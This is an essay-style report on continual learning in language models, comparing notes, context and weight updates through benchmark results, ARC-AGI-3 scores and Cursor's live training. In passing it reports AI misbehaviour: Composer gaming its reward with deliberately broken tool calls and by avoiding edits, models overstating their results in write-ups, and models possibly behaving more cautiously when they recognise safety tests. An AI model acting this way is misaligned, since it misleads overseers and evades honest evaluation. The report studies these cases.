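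One test problem, from the mathematician Paul Erdős, involves dividing the numbers from 1 to 2n into two sets of equal size and counting, for each difference k, the pairs with one number from each set that differ by k. The goal is to find how small the largest of these counts can be, as a fraction of n. Other tests included two problems about the properties of functions, a program for a graphics chip, two programming contests and a method for cleaning up noisy data from single cells. The table compares the results with those of the same model making 25,600 independent attempts with fixed weights, and with systems that, like AlphaEvolve, combine fixed models with a search program.

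| Problem | Best human result | Fixed models with a search program | Fixed gpt-oss-120b, independent attempts | gpt-oss-120b trained during the search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erdős problem (lower is better) | 0.380927 | 0.380924 | 0.380906 | 0.380876 |
| First function problem (lower) | 1.50973 | 1.50317 | 1.51004 | 1.50287 |
| Second function problem (higher) | 0.9015 | 0.9610 | 0.9344 | 0.9591 |
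| Chip program, microseconds (lower) | 1,371 | – | 5,390 | 1,161 |
| Geometry contest (higher) | 566,997 | 558,026 | 554,171 | 567,062 |
| Scheduling contest, millions (higher) | 847.67 | 848.37 | 772.43 | 848.41 |
| Cleaning cell data (higher) | 0.64 | 0.70 | 0.62 | 0.71 |

Training during the search gave the best result on every problem except the second function problem, where AlphaEvolve did better with fixed weights. On a second chip program, which isn't in the table, the trained model didn't significantly beat the best human entry.

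Some of these margins are tiny. In the scheduling contest, ALE-Agent, a system that used fixed copies of Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2, came within 0.01 percent of the trained model. On the Erdős problem, independent attempts by the fixed gpt-oss-120b beat AlphaEvolve, which had used the older Gemini 2.0 models. A stronger model can therefore make up for at least some of what training adds, and gpt-oss-120b is far behind the best models of late 2026. The gain on the chip program is more impressive, because the trained model's version ran more than four times as fast as the best from independent attempts.

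### The parts played by memory and training

Independent attempts can't build on one another, so the table doesn't separate the benefit of training from that of remembering past solutions. Yuksekgonul and colleagues separated the two effects for the chip program by turning each part off. The figures are the best programs' running times in microseconds.

| | Every attempt starts from scratch | Attempts start from stored solutions |
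|---|---|---|
| Fixed weights | 5,352 | 2,061 |
| Weights trained during the search | 5,274 | 1,203 |

Training barely helped without the store of past solutions. With fixed weights, the store made the best program 2.6 times as fast, and adding training multiplied its speed by another 1.7. Only training and the store together beat the best human program, which ran in 1,371 microseconds.

The kind of training also mattered. When the team kept the store but used ordinary reinforcement learning, the best program took 1,986 microseconds, hardly better than with fixed weights. These results come from single runs on one problem, and the team says more tuning might have improved the weaker versions. All versions made the same number of attempts, but the trained ones needed extra computation to update the weights.

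A fairer comparison would be with a fixed model that could read its earlier attempts and reason about them. The team did run OpenEvolve, an open version of AlphaEvolve, with the same model and number of attempts. But its prompts became so long that many responses hit the context limit of about 33,000 tokens before the model had finished, which may partly explain OpenEvolve's weaker results on the function problems.

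None of this measures transfer to other problems. The team designed the method to solve one problem and discards the trained model afterwards. The chip program did generalize to an older chip that was not used in training, where it ran about twice as fast as the best human entry. But that generality is a property of the program, which could be saved in a file for a fixed model to use.

### Generalising from context and from training

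A more direct comparison gives one copy of a model some information in its context window and trains another copy on the same information. Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025) did this with Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*. They used made-up facts, many about made-up things, so the model couldn't already know the answers. For example, the model might learn that "femp are more dangerous than glon" and then have to choose whether glon are less or more dangerous than femp.

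On an existing set of descriptions of fictional celebrities, the model with the descriptions in its context window answered nearly all the reversed questions correctly. The fine-tuned model scored close to zero because it always chose a name that had ended a sentence in training, regardless of the question. The fixed model also did clearly better on simple logical deductions, such as concluding from "all glon are yomp" and "all troff are glon" that all troff are yomp.

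The most realistic test used facts about 110 kinds of animals and objects, with the important words replaced by nonsense. A model might read that gruds (dogs) are abmes (mammals) and that abmes are rony (warm-blooded), and have to work out that gruds are rony. The context window had a smaller advantage over fine-tuning in this test. Fine-tuning did better than chance on reversals, possibly because the other facts about an animal provided clues. The context window helped very little on the hardest questions, where the training material gave only the larger group an animal belonged to and the model had to infer everything else.

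Lampinen and colleagues then improved the training by prompting a model with the material in its context window to rephrase it, reverse it and draw conclusions by linking different documents. They added the output to the training set, and the fine-tuned model then often did better than the fixed model with the original documents in context. O'Neill and colleagues also found that varied examples help a model use new facts. The trained model's advantage therefore depended on reasoning that a fixed model had already done.

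Both models had the same information, except that on the largest datasets the fixed model was given only an eighth of the documents, because it performed worse with longer contexts. The comparison did not equalize computation, which the trained model does mostly before the questions and the fixed model does for each question. The test questions were new, but nearly all of them could be answered by combining stated facts. In a preliminary test of a skill, the model learned rules for transforming expressions, similar to the rules of calculus, and had to apply them in new combinations. Using the context window again worked better than training, especially when there were few examples.

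*Latent learning* (2025), also led by Lampinen, argues that an episodic memory, a store of particular experiences, complements learning in the weights because a system can reuse the experiences flexibly. The refund agent illustrates why this might be true. Training on corrections about late parcels would adjust its weights for questions about refunds. If the manager later asks which courier causes the most delays, the original transcripts contain the answer, but training may not have preserved any of it in the weights.

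*What are the real problems of continual learning?* notes that a model cannot hold unlimited retrieved documents in context or be trained on unlimited synthetic text. The essay therefore leaves open whether combining notes, retrieval and occasional training will be enough for new experience to build on earlier experience.

### Improving the prompt and the weights together

*Learning, Fast and Slow* (Tiwari, Sareen and colleagues, 2026) combined reinforcement learning with changes to the model's prompt. The main model was Qwen3-8B, which has 8 billion weights. After every six training steps, a program called GEPA improved the instructions in the prompt. It ran the model on upcoming problems, had another language model criticise the attempts, and used the criticism to write new instructions. It kept four or eight versions that worked well on different problems, and the next six training steps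 used all of them.

Combining reinforcement learning with prompt improvement matched the best score from reinforcement learning alone in a third as many training steps on two tasks, predicting the output of computer code and checking claims that require several documents. On mathematics, reinforcement learning alone needed about 1.4 times as many steps as the combination. Fitted curves suggest that the combination's final scores would also be higher, for example 47.4 percent instead of 43.0 percent on code and 25.0 percent instead of 17.3 percent on checking claims. These comparisons count training steps, but improving the prompts also takes further attempts and a second model, so the reduction in computing may be smaller than the reduction in steps.

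The team also tested the trained weights and the improved prompts separately. On claim checking, the model scored 11.6 percent with only the trained weights, 10.6 percent with only the improved prompts, and 21.2 percent with both. The separate scores probably underestimate each method, because the weights and prompts had developed together. On mathematics, the weights accounted for almost all the improvement from 20.0 to 47.2 percent. The mathematics model had been prepared differently and was worse at following instructions, which would make any prompt less useful.

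In a path-finding task where the model at first scored almost nothing, reinforcement learning alone made hardly any progress for 250 steps because there were almost no successes to reward. When it was combined with prompts improved through written criticism, the model started to improve at around step 50. The criticism could show where a failed path had gone wrong, and the improved prompts led to a few successes that training could then build on. This suggests that when a model learns after deployment, notes bring the first improvement and weight updates extend it.

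The combined method and reinforcement learning alone scored about the same on tests from other fields once both had reached the same level on their training task. The combined method needed less training to reach that level, but there is no sign that it produced more general skills.

### Whether one task helps with the next

*What are the real problems of continual learning?* gives the example of a mathematician whose knowledge of hundreds of concepts makes the next one faster to learn. It describes this kind of cumulative learning as the weakest area for current language models. Training can instead make a network worse at learning anything new, an effect called loss of plasticity.

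Tiwari and colleagues trained one model on mathematics with reinforcement learning alone and another with their combined method. They then used ordinary reinforcement learning to train both to check claims. The first model's score fell to almost zero within 40 steps and never recovered. The second did about as well as a model that had skipped the mathematics, so its earlier training did not hurt it but gave it no head start. When the earlier subject was physics, the first model finished at 19.9 percent and the second at 24.2 percent.

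The team also switched tasks every 200 steps within a single run. On the second task, predicting the output of code, reinforcement learning alone raised the score from 18.5 to 21.1 percent, while the combined method reached 39.8 percent. This suggests the combined method adapts better to change, but the tasks had too little in common to test whether learning one helped with another.

*When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* compares eight methods on a similar series of tasks, again mostly with Qwen3-8B. The model learned to use software tools, then to answer questions about company finances, and then about biology, with 500 training examples for each task. GEPA, which changes only the prompt, improved quickly on the finance task but lost almost all of that gain after the biology stage. Self-distillation was the only method that finished with all three scores at or above their starting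 levels.

The study concludes that prompts alone are not enough in most of the situations it tested. But GEPA's losses in this series are simple to remedy. The experiment carried one prompt through all three stages and let each stage rewrite it. A scaffold could instead keep the prompts separate and load the right one, as with the material on Manchu and Kalamang. The three tasks also have no obvious structure in common, so this series tests how well a method retains skills but provides little evidence about transfer.

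The weight updates were also limited to about 16 training steps at each stage, compared with the hundreds that Tiwari and colleagues used, so a longer run might have changed the ranking. The study specifies an equal computing budget for every method, but the methods used it very differently, and some generated thousands of extra questions and answers.

### Facts that change and facts that stay the same

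In another part of the study, the model had to learn facts that changed on Wikipedia between November 2025 and February 2026 without losing facts that had stayed the same. The researchers scored answers from 0 to 1 by how closely their wording matched the correct answers. GEPA scored highest on changed facts, at up to 0.24, but its score on unchanged facts fell from 0.32 to 0.26. With self-distillation, the score on unchanged facts fell from about 0.30 to 0.15.

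Much of this damage disappeared when the researchers removed the many Wikipedia edits that had changed only formatting or wording, and so contained no new fact to learn, and gave partial credit for nearly correct answers. Self-distillation then no longer harmed accuracy on unchanged facts, but it didn't teach the model the changed ones either. Reinforcement learning did best, reaching about 0.22 on changed facts at the last stage, compared with 0.17 for the untrained model, while its score on unchanged facts held steady.

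GEPA's results in the original test need particular caution because its optimiser chose prompts by their scores on a validation set that contained changed facts but no unchanged ones. The optimiser could therefore write some of the answers straight into the prompt, and it was not penalised for making other answers worse. More importantly for judging fixed models, none of the eight methods could search current Wikipedia, which is how a fixed model would normally keep up with such changes.

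### Patterns that last from year to year

The study also includes a series whose stages are related. The model read companies' annual reports from 2015 to 2020, one year at a time, and predicted whether each company's share price would rise or fall over the following 30 days. Some lessons, such as how companies describe their risks, might apply in later years, but lessons about one year's market might not.

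Self-distillation reached about 62 percent accuracy on later years, while GEPA, the ACE playbook and ordinary reinforcement learning all got worse on them. GEPA's prompt had filled up with general advice about financial analysis that didn't help with future reports. This looks like the transfer that advocates of changing the weights expect, but each year had only 50 test reports. On a single year, 62 percent means 31 correct answers, and coin tosses would do at least that well about 6 percent of the time. With eight methods compared, it wouldn't be surprising if one scored that high by luck.

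In the last series, which comes closest to office work, an agent carried out connected steps in a copy of Gmail, such as creating a label, renaming it and then applying it to an email. On chains of three steps, a playbook of written lessons raised the success rate of a model with 32 billion weights from 32.4 to 46.5 percent. Fine-tuning raised the success rate of a model with 8 billion weights from zero to 40.0 percent, but the fine-tuned model's rate fell to 6.7 percent on chains of ten steps.

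Both methods improved performance on sequences where each step depends on the one before. The results don't show which method is better, because the models differed in size and the smaller one learned by copying successful work from a stronger agent, while the larger one used lessons from earlier attempts. The gains were also measured in only one program. A test of transfer could move both agents to a calendar program, where creating, renaming and applying event categories would involve similar steps but different menus.

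## What deployed systems show

The leading commercial models are much more capable than the ones researchers trained in these experiments, and customers use them with fixed weights. These commercial models' performance on unfamiliar work is the best available evidence of how much a model can do with context and notes, without further training.

### Games without instructions

The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) introduced a set of puzzle games whose rules and goals players have to work out by playing. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured squares and can press a few keys, click on a square or undo a move. The first level of each game is easy, and later levels combine ideas from earlier ones. The designers left out words, numbers and familiar symbols so that general knowledge would help as little as possible.

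For each completed level, the basic score is

(h / a)²

where a is the number of moves the player made and h is roughly the median among people who completed the level on first seeing the game. A player that needs twice as many moves as h scores 25 percent on that level, and one that needs ten times as many scores 1 percent. Later levels count for more. Reasoning and note-taking don't count as moves, so a model can think for as long as it likes before each one.

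At least two of the ten people who tried each ARC-AGI-3 game solved it completely. In March 2026, the best models scored between 0.1 and 0.5 percent. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that by November, GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 70.3 percent on the standard setup and 100 percent on an adapted one. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* attributes both scores to the earlier GPT-6 Astra.

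| Model | Month in 2026 | Standard setup | Adapted setup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March | 0.5% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 7.8% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | October | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | 70.3% | 100% |

Most people would not get a perfect score. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average human tester scored 48 percent on the public games, which are easier than the ones in the table.

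### What the adapted setup changed

The two setups run the same model with the same weights, so the change of scaffold alone produced the difference in scores. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* therefore warns readers against treating the two scores as results of one test. But the shared weights make the comparison more useful for the question of online learning.

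OpenAI had noticed the problem in July, when GPT-5.6 Sol did surprisingly badly. The standard scaffold deleted the model's private reasoning after every move. The model could see its past moves and its brief comments on them, but not the plans behind them, so it had to work out the game again each time. Once the record passed 175,000 characters, the scaffold also deleted the oldest moves. When OpenAI kept the reasoning between moves and compacted the record when it grew too long, the score on the 25 public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 percent, and the model wrote about a sixth as much text.

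With GPT-6 Astra at its highest reasoning setting, the same two changes raised the score from 62.7 to 98.6 percent and cut the run's cost from $26,098 to $17,332. The lower score reflected the scaffold's poor memory, so it was not evidence that fixed models can't learn a new game.

On the standard setup, Astra partly made up for this by writing very dense notes. In a game with adjustable coloured bars, it recorded a plan as "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1", where the first number in each step stands for a colour. In a separate trial, ARC Prize let it write and run programs. For a maze with guards, it first wrote a program to find its way around, then one for combat and one to predict the guards' patrols. Another program checked its predictions against what happened. Each program handled something the earlier ones had left out, and all were stored in files.

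This is a short version of the process Byrnes thinks fixed models can't sustain, in which each new idea depends on the last. However, the model had probably seen mazes, guards and patrols in training, even if it hadn't seen this particular game. The games are also short, since people can finish one in about 20 minutes and most take only a few minutes. Byrnes expects fixed models to fall behind people somewhere between a minute and a century. Astra used fewer moves than the human baseline on 96 percent of levels, so in simple games this doesn't happen within the first 20 minutes.

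ARC-AGI-3 can't show whether experience with one game helps with the next, because its designers made sure the games had little in common. They considered two games too similar if one program could solve both and be at least 50 percent shorter than two separate programs combined.

Some of the skill may also come from training on similar puzzles. When the foundation tested Gemini 3 on an earlier ARC benchmark, the model correctly matched numbers to colours, although the prompt didn't mention the colour code. This suggests the older puzzles were well represented in its training data. Developers could likewise have trained newer models on invented games. The models' weights would still be fixed during the test, but the models would have less to learn during it.

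### From test-time training to notes

Earlier ARC contests favoured systems that changed their weights. The breakthrough in 2024 was test-time training, which adjusts a model's weights on the puzzle it is trying to solve. A system using this method scored 53.5 percent on the first ARC benchmark. The 2025 winners also used it, with a model of 4 billion weights, and scored 24 percent on the second benchmark.

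One of the top-ranked agents in the 2026 contest scored 75.56 percent on the public ARC-AGI-3 leaderboard without training any weights on the test games (Frieder, 2026, *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*). It uses an open model with 176 billion weights, compressed to run on a single graphics card. The agent tries a few moves at a time to test a guess about the rules. It records confirmed rules, rejected guesses and reusable scripts in files that remain available when its context window fills up. One submission switched to a second set of weights after six hours, but Frieder had trained those in advance.

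The shift may have happened because better models can do more with a record of their own attempts. The small models of 2024 could hardly reason about a new puzzle, so training on it was the best way to adapt them. Nobody has compared Frieder's agent with a version that has the same computing budget but trains on each game as it plays.

### Mathematics over a day and over longer projects

In October 2026, the First Proof project gave five AI systems ten research mathematics problems to solve in 24 hours without human help (First Proof, 2026). Each problem had a known solution of at most 12 pages. GPT-6 Astra on its own solved seven, at a total cost of $36. ProofCouncil, a scaffold that uses Astra as its base model, solved nine for $1,888, about 50 times as much. In the previous round, which used different problems, ProofCouncil solved seven and the OpenAI model tested at the time solved five.

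The most famous results of the autumn are harder to interpret. In November, Levent Alpöge, working with Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how prime numbers are distributed. Anthropic is not known to have disclosed any changes to Claude's weights during the work. But even if the weights never changed, Alpöge could learn throughout the project, so we can't tell from this case whether online learning is necessary.

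On 24 November, OpenAI released papers that settled two major problems in optimisation, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Research* news page. One disproves the polynomial Hirsch conjecture, which held that a short path along the edges connects any two corners of a many-dimensional solid. The other gives an algorithm for linear programming, which means finding the best plan under a set of linear limits. The number of steps the algorithm takes doesn't depend on how many digits the input numbers have. OpenAI is not known to have said whether it updated any weights while its system worked on these problems, so this case also leaves open whether a highly capable system needs to keep training. OpenAI could have used a fixed model with a long record of attempts, or trained the model on easier variants of the problems, as Google DeepMind did with AlphaProof.

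These proofs rule out one argument for online learning, that current AI fails at hard mathematics because it can't keep learning. They don't establish whether the systems formed new concepts. The mathematician Terence Tao faults current AI proofs for lacking understanding, according to AIAIAI.FYI. Faisal reports that the ARC Prize team sees the year's results as evidence that AI can work exhaustively through open problems once people have stated them formally. The team's next benchmark, planned for early 2027, will test whether AI can come up with new ideas. A developer could make the mathematical evidence much more informative by publishing a record of which weights changed during a project and when.

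### Judgement about research

An experienced researcher's sense of which experiment to run next is one of the best candidates for a skill that notes can't hold. Jaffe and Sherburn (October 2026) tested it in *TasteVal* on eight open-ended AI research tasks. Each model designed experiments and drew conclusions, while a separate coding agent, the same for every model, ran the experiments. Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient with computing power as the best attempt on each task by any of 24 recruited experts.

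Models did much worse when they had to judge an idea without trying it. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (August 2026) asked models to choose the better proposal in 92 pairs of plans for AI safety research. The best model agreed with experts 60 percent of the time, compared with an estimated 77 percent for people. If each pair counts once, that is 55 out of 92, and coin tosses would do at least as well about 4 percent of the time. Newer models did no better when Sarah Wang repeated the test in November. Two scored close to chance, and GPT-6.2 Astra scored below it.

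Feedback could explain much of the difference. In TasteVal, a model that guesses badly gets a disappointing result and can correct course in the next experiment, whereas in TASTE it only has to choose between two proposals. Kahneman and Klein's conditions for skilled intuition support this explanation, since the outcome of a safety proposal may not be clear for years, and there are few records from which a model could have learned to predict it.

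Feedback wasn't enough when Epoch AI asked models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they hadn't seen (*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, 7 October). After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 percent of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2 percent. Both overstated their results in their write-ups. Two newer models came closer, but they already knew of the method. Models seem to be better at choosing good experiments within a defined task than at finding an idea that makes the task much easier, though the two tests used different models and tasks.

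None of these tests shows what would have happened if the models' weights had changed during the work. Fable 5 might have failed because it couldn't learn from its own experiments, or because it never thought of a promising method. Training on failed experiments would help more with the first problem than the second.

The tests also measure single projects. TasteVal reports that models' efficiency with experiments has doubled about every three months since December 2025, but this compares successive models rather than tracking whether one model becomes a better researcher with practice. The rise in ARC-AGI-3 scores from 0.5 to 70.3 percent likewise took several new releases. Even if a refund agent learned an unfamiliar returns system in one afternoon, its manager would still have to find out whether it improved over several months.

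### Training on live use at Cursor

Cursor, the maker of the coding assistant whose Tab model changes several times a day, has also updated a larger model from live use. In the company's own account, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, describe a cycle that takes about five hours:

1. The editor records how users respond to the work of Composer, Cursor's coding agent.
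2. Cursor collects billions of tokens of these interactions and turns the responses into rewards.
3. Reinforcement learning adjusts all of the model's weights.
4. Cursor tests the new version, and releases it if it has not become significantly worse at anything.

Cursor compared versions of Composer 1.5 by giving them to different users. With the improved version, edits were 2.28 percent more likely to stay in the user's code, users sent 3.13 percent fewer dissatisfied replies, and latency fell by 10.3 percent. These gains are small, though useful for a product with many users, and Jackson and colleagues don't report how many updates produced them.

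Live training also led to some unwanted behaviour. Cursor at first threw away examples in which Composer had called a tool incorrectly. Composer learned to make broken calls on tasks it was likely to fail, because the discarded examples carried no penalty. It also learned to put off risky edits by asking the user questions, since it wasn't penalised for code it hadn't written. The share of replies with edits would have dropped sharply if Cursor's engineers hadn't noticed and changed the reward.

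The cycle is fast, but it pools data from all users. A model trained this way can learn that programmers in general dislike long explanations. It is poorly suited to learning that one shop counts thirty days from delivery, because a few corrections make almost no difference among billions of tokens. If they did make a difference, the model might apply the rule at shops that count from purchase. Cursor says it is exploring versions for particular organisations, which would be closer to learning the employer-specific skills that Patel argues jobs depend on.

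Cursor's bigger improvements seem to come from conventional training. When it released Composer 2.5 in May 2026, Cursor called the model a substantial improvement and credited more training, more complex practice environments and new learning methods. Live updates appear to make small adjustments between these larger improvements.

### Whether frontier developers do the same

As of December 2026, no developer of the most capable general-purpose models is known to update the models' weights continuously from use, or to keep separately trained weights for each user. The nearest common product is fine-tuning for businesses. Transformer mentions that Google's Vertex AI service lets customers train LoRA adapters for Gemini, but the customer has to prepare the data and start the training.

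A developer could be making frequent shared updates without announcing them. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative notes that companies reveal little about how often they change a model while keeping its name. Such updates would resemble Cursor's and would still not teach the model about a particular shop.

### Why most developers keep weights fixed

Separate weights for each customer would make models much more expensive to run. A provider normally loads one copy of a model onto a group of chips and answers many customers' requests together, so each read of the weights from memory serves many requests. A model the size of Frieder's, with 176 billion weights, takes up 176 gigabytes at one byte per weight. Ten thousand retailers with their own copies would need 1.76 million gigabytes, and the provider could no longer process one retailer's requests together with another's.

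Adapters reduce this problem considerably. If each took 100 megabytes, ten thousand of them would need 1,000 gigabytes, plus one shared copy of the main model. The provider would still have to load the right adapter for each request and test ten thousand slightly different models. This might be affordable for an employer who would otherwise pay a person's salary, but it is harder to justify for someone who pays a small monthly fee to chat.

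User feedback is also hard to learn from. Jackson and colleagues call their training signal noisy and say they need large batches to make progress, which suggests that one customer seldom provides enough feedback. Feedback can be wrong, too. If an agent correctly refuses a shopper's false damage claim, the shopper will probably leave a bad rating, and an agent that learned from ratings alone would start to approve such claims.

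Training one shared model on everyone's conversations puts privacy at risk, because language models sometimes repeat passages from their training data. A customer's address from one retailer's transcripts could appear in an answer to another retailer. Separate weights for each retailer would avoid this, but would again add the cost of separate copies. With notes, the scaffold can block each retailer's access to the others' files.

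Safety testing is probably the hardest of these problems for the leading developers. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative gives the example of a coding assistant that learns from security researchers. Their questions are legitimate, but after six months the assistant may have learned a lot about breaking into computers since testers examined it. It may also learn to recognise the formal style of a safety test and behave more cautiously during tests than with ordinary users. Constant retesting could make this worse if the test conversations became training data, although a developer could exclude them.

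If something went wrong, investigators would also have to work out whether the cause was the original training, something the model learned later, or both. The initiative suggests limiting how far a model may drift from its tested version, logging what it has learned, and keeping the parts responsible for safe behaviour separate from the parts that change. None of these methods is fully developed.

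Cursor's cycle offers a compromise, because each version has to pass tests before release. Those tests can run every five hours because they are automated coding tasks. A safety institute checking whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon may ask experts to question it at length, which they can't do every five hours. A developer could release small updates after quick tests and repeat the full examination less often, but it would need some way to know that a small update hadn't had a large effect.

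Companies would have most of these reasons to keep weights fixed even if updates made models much better at their tasks. That nearly all deployed models are fixed is therefore weak evidence that fixed models are enough. It does suggest that the benefits of updating have not yet outweighed the trouble.

### How fast new models arrive

*Prosaic Continual Learning* relied on new releases to raise a fixed model's intelligence, and assumed one would arrive about every 50 days. GPT models came at close to that pace in 2026. ARC Prize's *Results* lists tests of GPT-5.6 on 9 July, GPT-6 on 2 September, GPT-6.1 on 29 September and GPT-6.2 on 17 November, at intervals of 55, 27 and 49 days. Anthropic's Fable models came more slowly. Fable 5 was tested on 9 June, Fable 5.1 on 1 September and Fable 5.2 on 9 November, at intervals of 84 and 69 days.

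New models are released often enough that a fixed model has little time to fall behind in general skills. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 72.6 percent on OSWorld 2.0, a test of office-style work on a computer, taking about 40 minutes per task. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7 percent and took about 75 minutes. The two models were released less than two months apart, and few employees improve that much in that time at work they already know.

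New releases help less with what a system has learned in one place. GPT-6.2 won't have learned how the shop counts its thirty days unless OpenAI happened to train it on the shop's records, which the shop may have good reason to keep private. The new model has to read the old notes. The rise in ARC-AGI-3 scores on the standard setup, which depends heavily on notes the model wrote for itself, suggests that it may well read them better. But a lesson that nobody wrote down is lost when a new model is released, as it is when a session ends.

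A new version of a model also doesn't necessarily have newer knowledge. Composer 2 and Composer 2.5 both started from Moonshot's open model Kimi K2.5, so the later one gained skill from further training without new pre-training.

Relying on new model releases for further training is hardest when the work builds on itself. Suppose a researcher's AI agent arrives at a useful new concept in the first week of a project. At OpenAI's recent pace, the next model would come about six weeks later. Until then the agent would have to work from its notes, and the new model would have the concept in its weights only if OpenAI had obtained those notes and trained on them.
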